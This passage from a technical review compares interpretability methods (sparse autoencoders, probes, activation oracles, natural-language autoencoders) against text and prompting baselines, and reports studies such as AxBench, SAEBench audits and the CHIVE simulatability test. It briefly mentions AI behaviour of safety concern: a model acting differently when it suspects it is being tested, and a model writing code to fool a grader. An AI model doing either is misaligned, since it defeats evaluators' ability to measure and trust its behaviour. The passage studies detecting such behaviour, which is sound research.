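Anything the method merely shares with the baseline improves L(M), but it has no added value, because the combined predictor already has it.

For example, suppose a trend line's forecasts of a benchmark score have a typical error of 4 points and an expert survey's have 5, with no bias in either. The survey can't replace the line. But if their errors are unrelated, the best average gives the line a weight of 0.61 and the survey 0.39, and its typical error is:

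√(4² × 5² / (4² + 5²)) ≈ 3.1

Adding the weaker forecast has cut the stronger one's error by more than a fifth. If the errors instead had a correlation of 0.8, because the experts mostly looked at the same line, the best weight for the survey would be zero. How much a method adds depends on both its accuracy and whether its mistakes differ from those of the other forecast.

To test this, researchers fit the weights on one set of cases and score the combination on another. They should also refit the baseline alone. If a reader's probabilities are too extreme, for instance, fitting will moderate them, and the combination will look better even if the tool contributes nothing.

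Researchers can skip the weights when an explanation is written and give it to the reader directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines simulatability as accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it on the same data. Karvonen and colleagues' experiment makes the same kind of comparison, since their tool users also had the transcript.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, prove a limit on how much accuracy a tool can add for an ideal reader:

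0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information that the tool's output adds about the model's answer beyond the transcript, the new input and anything the model has said about its reasons. If I is zero, an ideal reader gains nothing from the tool. It may still help real readers by drawing attention to a line in the transcript that they overlooked, or hurt them by suggesting something false.

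A method that is no more accurate than the baseline can still be worth using instead if it takes fewer resources to run. Mishra and colleagues' probe can flag a physics problem from a single prompt, before the model answers, while measuring the drop in confidence directly requires several queries and the correct answer.

### Equal information

Methods should be compared using the same information. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether activations help predict later events in a story, gives its text predictors the story up to the exact character where the researchers recorded the activations. The text predictors use the same stories, targets and fitting procedure as the activation probes, and the probes must beat predictors based on two different representations of the text.

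*Why2Speak* (2026) makes a less equal comparison. It trains probes to predict whether a model will decide to intervene, and compares them with a classifier that counts words in the prompt. Probes applied before the model reasoned did only modestly better than the classifier, while probes applied afterwards did much better. This supports the paper's claim that the prompt alone does not reveal the decision. But the later activations also reflect the model's written reasoning, which was not part of the classifier's input. Showing that activations contain information missing from the transcript would require a baseline that uses the reasoning too.

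A baseline can also include asking the model for its reasons. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small models to apply hidden rules to cases with ten listed facts, such as the details of a car for sale. Each predictor saw a model's answers to ten cases and had to predict its answers to others. For models not trained to explain themselves, predicting from the most similar case was 65.1% accurate. A language model that read all ten cases reached 75.0%, and adding the best interpretability tool raised this to 79.7%. The tool's skill is therefore 0.42 against the most similar case and 0.19 against the reader. For models trained to explain their rules honestly, the best tool reached 79.4%, but a reader that had each model complete the phrase "yes, because" or "no, because" reached 81.8%. Zhong and colleagues use the term *elicitation confounder* for this problem, in which a tool can seem to reveal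 something that the user could have learned by asking the model.

Extra information can favour the baseline as well. In the same experiment, a simple program built on the fact that the rules were decision trees took a vote among trees that fitted the ten cases, and reached 77.1% on the models without explanations. It beat the reader without using a language model. An auditor of a real model would not know the form of the rule, so the program is a useful reference point but not a fair comparison.

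### Equal tuning effort

Researchers tend to put more work into their own method than into its competitors, and a neglected baseline can make their method appear to win. Mishra and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.760. The table shows how large its lead would have looked against each of four baselines.

| Baseline | AUROC | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without examples | 0.480 | 0.280 |
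| Classifier on the model's written reasoning | 0.599 | 0.161 |
| Classifier on the words of the problem | 0.651 | 0.109 |
| Classifier on next-token uncertainty | 0.727 | 0.033 |

The language model had no labelled problems to learn from, while the probe had 134 for each prediction. Reporting only the first row would have made the gain from using activations look large. Mishra and colleagues tested all four and concluded that the probe performs about as well as the uncertainty classifier.

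Even the remaining lead may be slightly overstated, because 0.760 is the highest score among the model's 28 layers. Picking the best of many versions on the test cases favors versions that scored well by chance. *Why2Speak* avoids this by choosing the layer within the training data. A baseline with its own settings should be tuned the same way, on the same data.

Text-only baselines also vary in strength. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 for probes that separate safe from unsafe prompts, against 0.728 for the best text classifier. Alarming words appear in both the safe and unsafe prompts, and classifiers based on single words or pairs of words reached only 0.68. A language model that understood the sentences could have been a much stronger baseline. On prompts by other authors, the probes' AUROCs fell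 to between 0.669 and 0.840, and the text classifier's fell to 0.640.

A small adjustment to the baseline can shrink the measured gain. In the strictest LiveCodeBench test by Thomas and colleagues, persistence's 39% advantage over the historical mean fell to 33% when they weighted the mean by the number of problems in each month.

Unequal tuning matters less when the method that got more of it still doesn't win. Karvonen and colleagues refined the prompts for their interpretability tools by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each one. The tools still gave no improvement over the transcript reader, and a lack of tuning can't explain that result. If the tools had won, a fair comparison would have required a night of optimisation for the transcript reader too.

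## Sparse autoencoder features against probes, prompts and random directions

Much of the disagreement about whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are useful comes from the baselines researchers chose. Which baseline is fair depends on how an SAE learns its features and how people use those features.

### How an SAE learns its features

An SAE trains on activations that researchers record at one layer of a language model while the model processes ordinary text. For each activation h, a part called the encoder computes a value for every feature:

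z = f(W₁h + b₁)

W₁ holds learned weights, b₁ holds learned offsets, and f replaces negative or small values with zero. A second part, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from these values:

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Each column of W₂ is one feature's *direction*, a list of numbers as long as the activation itself. The rebuilt activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its value in z, plus a constant offset. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce a loss with two terms:

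loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes feature values towards zero, so a feature stays active only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the penalty, an SAE with enough features could copy the activation, and its features would be no easier to read than the original numbers.

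*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, notes that this penalty also shrinks the values of useful features. Newer designs therefore limit the number of active features more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest feature values for each activation and sets the rest to zero. A BatchTopK SAE keeps an average of k per activation across a batch, so some activations can have more active features than others.

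An SAE usually has far more features than there are numbers in the activation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on activations of 2,304 numbers from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. Training each SAE took 500 million tokens of text and about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

Researchers hope that sparse autoencoder features will be meaningful because they suspect that each of the model's activations is a sum of a few meaningful directions. If so, an autoencoder trained to rebuild each activation from only a few features may find those same directions.

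### From features to classifiers and steering

To make a classifier, a researcher runs the language model on labelled texts and passes its activations through the SAE's encoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) then calculate how much each feature's average value differs between the positive and negative texts. They keep the 16 or 128 features that differ most and fit a logistic regression to those features alone. An ordinary probe is a logistic regression fitted directly to the activations.

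Since the encoder computes z from h, an SAE can make the information in an activation easier for a classifier to use, but it can't add any. For instance, if one feature matches the concept, a few labelled examples may be enough to find it, whereas training an ordinary probe requires estimating a direction in thousands of dimensions. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore expected SAEs to help most when good labelled data were scarce.

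*Steering* uses a feature to change what the model writes. The researcher adds the feature's direction dⱼ to the activation while the model is running:

h′ = h + αmdⱼ

Here m is a typical large value of the feature, such as its maximum, and α sets the steering strength. Steering with a baseball feature is meant to make the model bring baseball into its answers. The answers don't change if α is too small and turn into nonsense if it is too large.

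### Sparse probing against ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes/no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. Their main tests used Gemma-2-9B. The baselines were five ordinary methods applied to activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks. They tried ten settings for each method.

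They used a "quiver of arrows" test to see whether SAEs would help a researcher who already has these methods. For each task, they picked the probe with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. The test measures something close to the added value defined earlier, except that the researcher picks one predictor instead of combining several.

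With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on the test data fell slightly. Adding an option can lower test performance because a probe that does well on the validation data by luck can displace a better one.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested harder conditions that were supposed to favour SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive cases from 5% to 95%. The procedure picked SAE probes for up to 40 tasks, but having them available still brought no average improvement. In two other conditions, the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels or changed the style or language of the test texts. The validation data then no longer resembled the test data, so they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse on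 average in both conditions.

One failure occurred because a feature's description was broader than the concept the feature had captured. The feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test texts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

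SAEs have improved since the first ones appeared in 2023, so a newer design might have performed better. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and found that newer ones were slightly better for probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a task closer to safety work, detecting harmful intent. In 2025, the team reported negative results and said it would give SAE research lower priority. Chanin (2026) lists this work among the cases in which supervised baselines beat SAEs, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

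### Where SAE classifiers did win

Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on one dataset. They used *max-pooling*, which takes each feature's highest value across all tokens instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues used max-pooling on 60 of their tasks, the share of comparisons that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

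But the ordinary probes in this comparison still used only the last token. The Anthropic team had given its baseline the whole text too, by taking the highest value of each number in the activation. That works poorly, because a single number in an activation usually has no meaning of its own and its maximum is not informative. A better baseline learns which tokens matter. An *attention-pooled* probe calculates:

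score = Σₜ aₜ(v · hₜ), where aₜ is proportional to exp(q · hₜ)

Here hₜ is the activation at token t. The learned vector v scores each token for the concept, and q determines the weights aₜ, which add up to 1. With these probes included as baselines, the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%, so much of the apparent benefit of SAEs had come from using the whole text.

The same question applies to a more favourable study by Gallifant and colleagues (2025), in which classifiers using all of an SAE's features beat probes on the last token. Lamsiyah and colleagues compare the two studies and agree that stronger pooled baselines shrink the SAEs' lead, but say pooling can't fully explain the disagreement, since both studies examined it. The studies also differed in their models, data, classifiers and methods of choosing features, and nobody has matched all of these. Gallifant's result could therefore hold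 in a fair comparison on some tasks.

Kantamneni and colleagues' data also contain a positive result for SAE features. CoLA, a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, has many wrong labels. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of its labels. On these disputed sentences, a single SAE feature agreed with the vote far more often than logistic regression did. This makes sense, because the regression was trained on the labels, while the feature was only selected using them. But the two had about the same accuracy across all sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

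### Steering against prompts and simple vectors

Someone who wants a model to write about baseball can also ask it to. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with prompting and other methods on 500 concepts at each of four sites (two layers in each of two Gemma models). For each concept, a language model wrote 72 texts that contained it, and the researchers paired these with 72 that did not. The supervised methods learned from these 144 examples.

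The simplest was the *difference in means*:

w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

This vector can be used to detect a concept, by measuring how far an activation points along w, or to steer the model towards the concept, by adding w to the activation. Wu and colleagues also included their own method, ReFT-r1, which learns one vector for both purposes, and LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights.

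For steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. The table gives averages over the four sites.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
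| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

For detection, most of the SAEs' deficit came from using automatically written descriptions to choose the features. Wu and colleagues took each concept from the description of an SAE feature, and first used that same feature to detect it. When they instead used the labelled examples to choose the feature that detected each concept best, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. A classifier that counts words reached 0.914, so even a well-chosen feature was barely better than word counts.

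Choosing SAE features with labels did not help steering. Prompting scored more than five times as high as SAE features chosen with or without labels. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAEs, because a direction that separates two sets of texts may not change what the model writes.

Wu and colleagues concede that poor descriptions explain at least part of the SAEs' weakness. The SAEs for the smaller model were also trained on a version without instruction tuning, but the tests used an instruction-tuned version.

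Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that choosing features better recovers much of the SAEs' steering performance. They matched SAE features to topic tags on posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. The SAEs then scored close to AxBench's LoRA result, but below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting is an unfair baseline because developers train models to follow instructions. That objection would matter in a comparison of methods for editing activations, but the same training is a good reason to use a prompt when the goal is to change the model's behavior.

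The rebuttal has a more serious limit. Its procedure discards features that seem unlikely to steer well, then keeps only the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag. The result therefore shows how well an SAE steers on topics for which it has a good feature. AxBench set its concepts in advance, and someone who needs to control a particular behaviour likewise can't choose a topic to suit the SAE.

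Features that are easy to describe are not necessarily good for steering either. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*) trained 90 SAEs on three models and ranked them by interpretability and by steering score. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.30. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed next-token probabilities, which improved steering by 52.5% over the best earlier selection method. Among these features, the correlation between interpretability and steering score was about zero.

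Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a newer comparison, CLaS-Bench, which tested ways to make a Llama model answer in a chosen language. A difference in means scored 84.5 when calculated from activations and 42.3 when calculated from SAE features. The two used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap, but the gap is in the same direction as AxBench's.

### Trained features against random ones

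Poor results on practical tasks leave open whether SAEs find the directions that a model really uses. Researchers usually judge this by *proxy metrics*, such as how well an SAE rebuilds activations or how easily its features can be described. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether an SAE could score well on these metrics without learning much. They trained ordinary SAEs alongside versions in which one part was random:

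- In the *frozen decoder* version, the feature directions are random and never change.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder* version, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)
- In the *frozen encoder* version, the weights that determine which inputs activate a feature are random and never change.

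To score interpretability, one language model described a feature from passages that activate it, and another used the description to predict which of 100 new passages would also activate it. Half of the new passages did, so guessing would score 0.50. Trained SAEs scored 0.90, and the best SAE with a random part scored 0.87. For *sparse probing*, which here means classifying texts with a single feature, the scores were 0.72 and 0.69.

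*Causal editing* tests whether editing features can change one fact and leave others alone. The researchers might replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The trained SAE scored 0.72, and the best version with a random part scored 0.73.

These near-ties come from different random versions, so together they make the random versions look stronger than they are. The next table shows the full results for BatchTopK SAEs at one layer of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs.

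| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder nearly matched the trained SAE on probing but fell far behind on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons across all layers, models and designs.

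The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests, because training can turn each direction a long way towards something useful without breaking the 0.8 limit. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only 0.31. The causal editing score then fell to 0.68, still close to the trained SAE's score.

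The result for the fully frozen versions is more troubling, because the best of their 73,728 random features classified texts almost as well as the best trained one. With that many features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. A high score in sparse probing is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder learned anything in training.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions so they could compare an SAE's features with the true directions. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of the directions, some of which appeared far more often than others. Four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them and BatchTopK recovered 3.

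Almost all the recovered directions were common ones, since these contribute most to the reconstruction error that training reduces. This bias is a problem for a safety tool, because dangerous behaviour may well be rare. But fitting 3,200 directions into 100 dimensions makes the problem very hard, and nobody knows how closely it resembles a real language model. TopK did not keep its advantage on real activations, where versions with random parts also performed nearly as well.

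### How reliable the metrics are

If a metric can't separate good SAEs from bad ones, a tie on that metric is weak evidence about the quality of either SAE. Chanin examined six metrics from SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs, including those Korznikov and colleagues used for interpretability, probing and editing.

He first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, so that any difference was noise. Two single scores differed reliably only if the gap was at least 0.035 in sparse probing with one feature, or 0.016 in interpretability. These thresholds are only a rough guide to other SAEs, but by them the 0.03 gap in interpretability between trained and partly random SAEs is probably real, while a gap of that size in probing could be noise.

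Two of the other metrics failed outright. *Spurious correlation removal* measures how much deleting some features reduces a bias that researchers built into a classifier. *Targeted probe perturbation* measures whether deleting features damages one probe without damaging related ones. When Chanin deleted 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training had made the SAEs worse. He also built a perfect SAE from the known directions in an artificial dataset. At the standard setting, it scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

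Sparse probing did better, as its scores on the artificial data generally rose when an SAE matched the true directions more closely. The most reliable version used Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks instead of SAEBench's original five. But probing could also miss large differences between SAEs. With 16 features, nearly every trained SAE classified single true features with more than 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

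The audit therefore makes the near-ties in Korznikov and colleagues' results weaker evidence that trained features are no better than random ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics and don't draw that conclusion themselves. The audit gives SAEs much less support against ordinary probes and prompts, because those comparisons measured text classification or changes to the model's answers for their own sake, not as a proxy for feature quality.

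### The case for discovery

Defenders of SAEs can accept all of these results and reply that an SAE might reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. The detection and steering tests don't measure this, because they all start with a concept that someone has already named. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that a reusable set of features can support this kind of exploration, even where supervised probes predict better.

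Kantamneni and colleagues found flaws in two datasets through SAE features. They noticed the wrong labels in CoLA because a feature for ungrammatical text kept responding to sentences labelled as grammatical. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a feature that mostly responded to full stops separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about style.

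They then found both faults with ordinary logistic regression. Its disagreements with the CoLA labels also pointed to wrongly labelled sentences, and when they ran the other classifier on 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. This shows that SAEs were not necessary. But the researchers had already found the faults with the SAE before they tried the baseline, and it is much easier to recognise a known fault than to notice a new one.

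SAEs have some practical advantages for this work. Public websites describe many features, and a single SAE can separate several patterns that an ordinary classifier would blend into one score. But the descriptions can mislead. One feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 was automatically described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". Chanin also cites a finding that two SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds share only about 30% of their features, so what an investigator discovers may depend on which SAE she uses.

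If the discovery claim is right, people with an SAE should find more true and unexpected things than people without one. A direct test would give several teams the same datasets, the same amount of time and the same language model to help them read. The organisers would plant faults in some of the datasets, including rare ones, so that they could calculate the share each team found. The other datasets would be ordinary ones whose faults nobody knew. One team would get a trained SAE, one would get a frozen version with its own automatic descriptions, and one would get only the texts and ordinary probes.

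Each team would submit a ranked list of suspected faults before anyone checked them, with a prediction about new data for each one. For the ChatGPT dataset, one prediction might be that deleting the last character of every text will lower a classifier's AUROC. People who didn't know which team had made each suggestion would run the checks, and a team's score would be the number of different faults confirmed among, say, its first twenty suggestions. Repeating the test with a second trained SAE would show how much the result depended on the random seed. If the team with the frozen SAE did as well as the one with the trained SAE, the benefit would have come from looking through thousands of described groups of passages rather than from anything the SAE had learned about the model.

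## Whether explanations help predict what a model will do

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's behaviour. Researchers can use it to test any kind of explanation, whether it comes from SAE features, an activation oracle or the model itself. The natural baseline is the same observer's predictions without the explanation.

### Two forms of simulatability

In the basic form of a simulatability test, the observer studies some of a model's decisions together with explanations, then predicts the model's decisions on new inputs. In the *counterfactual* form, the observer sees one input, the model's response and an edited version of the input, and predicts whether the response will change. This tests more directly whether the explanation has identified a cause.

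Suppose a model turns down a loan application and explains that the applicant's income is too low. An observer who believes this will predict an approval if the income doubles, and another refusal if only the applicant's address changes. If the model does the opposite in both cases, the explanation was wrong.

The test can go wrong if the explanation gives away the decision the observer has to predict. Anyone who reads "the income is too low" can tell that the model refused, even if income had nothing to do with it. The observer should therefore see explanations only for other decisions.

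The edit can also change too much. Suppose a model's explanation for answering that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is that the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. If the next question compares a pea with a dollar bill, an observer can't predict the model's answer from this explanation alone, because it doesn't give the bill's weight. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues take this example from Chen and colleagues (2023), who applied the counterfactual form to language models' explanations of their own answers. Chen's team measured observers' accuracy only with the explanations, so the scores don't show how much the explanations helped.

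### Early tests with a control

Colin and colleagues (2022) had participants study an image classifier's decisions and then predict its decisions on new images. While studying, some participants also saw heat maps of the parts of each image that had influenced the decision, and a control group did not. How much the heat maps helped varied widely across three tasks.

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, used GPT-4 as the observer so that they could test many explanations cheaply. They wrote yes/no questions on 12 topics, such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas, and asked two small language models to answer them. They avoided questions with a correct answer because an explanation could help the observer predict those answers by teaching it the subject, without explaining anything about the model. For example, a calculus lesson would help an observer predict the answers of a model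 that is good at calculus.

For each new question, GPT-4 received the model's answers to the ten most similar questions, with or without explanations. The new questions included details that did not appear in the earlier ones. The explanations came from four methods. One provided a similar question that the model had answered differently, another prompted the model to explain its answer, and two scored how much each word had influenced the answer.

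Averaged over all topics, no method beat GPT-4 without explanations. How much explanations seemed to help depended heavily on the baseline. For one model's hiring decisions, always predicting its average answer gave an error of 0.14, where 0 is a perfect match with the model's probabilities. GPT-4's error was 0.02 or 0.03 with explanations and 0.02 without them.

An observer that couldn't use explanations at all would have produced the same null result. Mills and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could use them by giving it explanations they knew to be true, and its predictions improved.

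### How CHIVE finds its test cases

ALMANACS used templates and models that are now old. The 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues tests newer tools on behaviour that arose in real conversations. Its test cases come from CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated pipeline with four steps:

1. *Sample.* The target model responds 30 times to each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.
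2. *Screen.* Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question for recognising the behaviour in a single response.
3. *Investigate.* An Opus agent edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and another model applies the yes/no question to each. The agent runs about 10 to 15 of these experiments for each behaviour.
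4. *Verify.* A model acting as judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and weakly supported investigations drop out.

The earlier example of a coding error, which Gemma-3-27B made because of misleading parameter names, came from this pipeline. A user had asked Gemma to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds the result down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made an equivalent mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent changed the parameter names to a and b, Gemma made the error in 1 of 30.

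Further experiments narrowed down the cause. With the names "upper" and "lower", Gemma was wrong about 57% of the time. Removing the rest of the script made no real difference, and the error rate was 93%. Adding a comment that explained the parameters only reduced the rate to 73%.

Karvonen and colleagues build *claims* only from the measured results, not from the agent's written explanations, many of which probably miss part of the cause. Each claim is that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discard the cases in between, because chance variation could put those on the wrong side of the 30-point threshold.

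The false claims are hard to dismiss because each describes an edit that the agent had thought worth testing. Karvonen and colleagues also removed claims that had vague mechanisms, involved edits that changed several things at once, or reported results that didn't recur in a second run. This reduced the set for Gemma from 4,433 claims to 1,294.

The researchers knew the outcomes before they asked for any predictions, so this is a held-out test rather than a prospective one. They took some care to prevent leaks. For example, the model that described each edit had no information about its effect.

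### Three tools against a transcript reader

In the baseline condition, Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and a claim, then gave a probability that the claim was true. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. With an activation oracle, it chose a passage and asked a question about it. With a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), it chose up to 32 positions in the text per call and received a written description of the activation at each. With an SAE, it received the 15 most active features at each position and their descriptions.

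Karvonen and colleagues repeated the Gemma test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro as predictors. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Predictor sees | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on claims where the edit mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on claims where the edit had little effect. Overall, its accuracy fell by about two points.

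The tools also didn't help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, whether or not it wrote out its reasoning before answering. Writing out the reasoning raised the transcript reader's AUROC to 0.87. A baseline that high might leave little room for improvement, so Karvonen and colleagues looked separately at claims on which the reader had low confidence. Its AUROC on these was 0.78, and the tools still didn't improve it.

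Changing the number of tool calls or text positions moved the AUROC from the baseline by −0.012 to +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. A very small benefit is still possible, but it probably wouldn't justify using the tools for predictions like these.

### Why the tools did not help

The NLA changed Opus's yes/no answer on 16% of the claims where the edit mattered and 10% of the others, so Opus did not ignore it. Over four fifths of these changes were to predicting no effect. This explains the pattern in Opus's accuracy with the NLA, since a general shift towards "no effect" raises accuracy on false claims and lowers it on true ones.

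Each claim is about a relationship between a feature of the prompt and a behaviour. The NLA usually described both, but almost never the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model search the NLA's output for explicit statements that the feature caused the behaviour. It found one for only 3 (0.6%) of the 479 claims in which the edit mattered. Searching the NLA's descriptions for every position raised the figure to only 1.2%, so Opus's choice of positions doesn't explain the low rate.

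Weaker clues were more common. The NLA's output contained some support for the proposed cause for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. These clues alone predicted whether a claim was true better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60. But adding them to the transcript reader's predictions raised its AUROC by only 0.001, because the reader could already get nearly all of that information from the text.

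In one case, the NLA's descriptions helped Opus predict what Gemma would do. Gemma had recommended MiniLM, a model that cannot generate text, for building a chatbot. Opus estimated the probability that adding a requirement to answer in natural language would change the recommendation. Nothing in the descriptions distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, so Opus inferred that the requirement would have no effect and lowered its probability from 0.50 to 0.25. The recommendation did not change.

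In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up "xqc", a channel name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The NLA described famous streamers. Because xqc is famous, Opus concluded that Gemma had chosen the name for that reason and that changing the default would not affect which channel it looked up. The transcript-only predictor had leaned towards the right answer because the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt.

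These results don't show whether the causal information is missing from the activations or the tools fail to extract it. Better-trained tools might find it if it is there, but otherwise researchers may have to study the model's weights or trace its computations instead.

### How far the result reaches

Anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens, so nobody needs a tool to predict these outcomes. Karvonen and colleagues call their test a proxy for cases that can't be checked this way, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. They argue that any test of behavioural explanations has this limitation because it needs known outcomes. A failure on checkable cases removes one reason for trusting the tools elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that they fail there.

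Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in short stories. Safety investigations often concern more elaborate behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader. A model may represent such behaviour more distinctly, which would make it easier for a tool to detect. Investigators also tend to focus on unusually specific or surprising tool outputs, which may be more informative than the average output in this test.

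Karvonen and colleagues allowed tools that read activations but excluded methods that change them while the model is running, because a predictor could use these to approximate the experiment it was supposed to predict. The exclusion was necessary for a fair test, but it means the result is not evidence about steering or other interventions. The kinds of tools they tested have also helped in auditing games, where the behaviour comes from deliberate extra training.

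### Guessing the causes without the tool

One defense of these tools is that they are meant to suggest hypotheses, which investigators then check by other means. Researchers used NLAs this way to find the faulty training data behind Claude's Russian answers.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the tool was needed, using all four case studies from the NLA paper in which the tool had suggested a cause. They described each behaviour without its cause to two older Claude models and asked each model ten times about each behaviour for its five best hypotheses. Both models' training had ended before the NLA paper appeared. The table shows how many times out of ten the published cause was the model's first guess, and how many times it was among the first three.

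| Behaviour and published cause | Opus 4.1: first guess | Opus 4.1: first three | Opus 4.5: first guess | Opus 4.5: first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in Russian: mismatched training data | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Ignores a wrong calculator result: had already worked out the answer | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Completes a couplet: chose the rhyme in advance | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Repeats a wrong answer: memorised it in training | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

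The published cause was therefore among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time in every case. This weakens the argument that the NLA was needed to think of these hypotheses, though the check is small. Karvonen and colleagues knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so they could have unintentionally included a hint. Listing the right cause among five is also less useful than knowing which of the five is right. A tool might help with that choice, but the tools did not help in the main test, which roughly measured the ability to choose between plausible causes.

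Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools may still be useful for scanning many transcripts for anything odd. Their check doesn't test this use, because it started with behaviours that someone had already noticed.

### Explanations that models give of themselves

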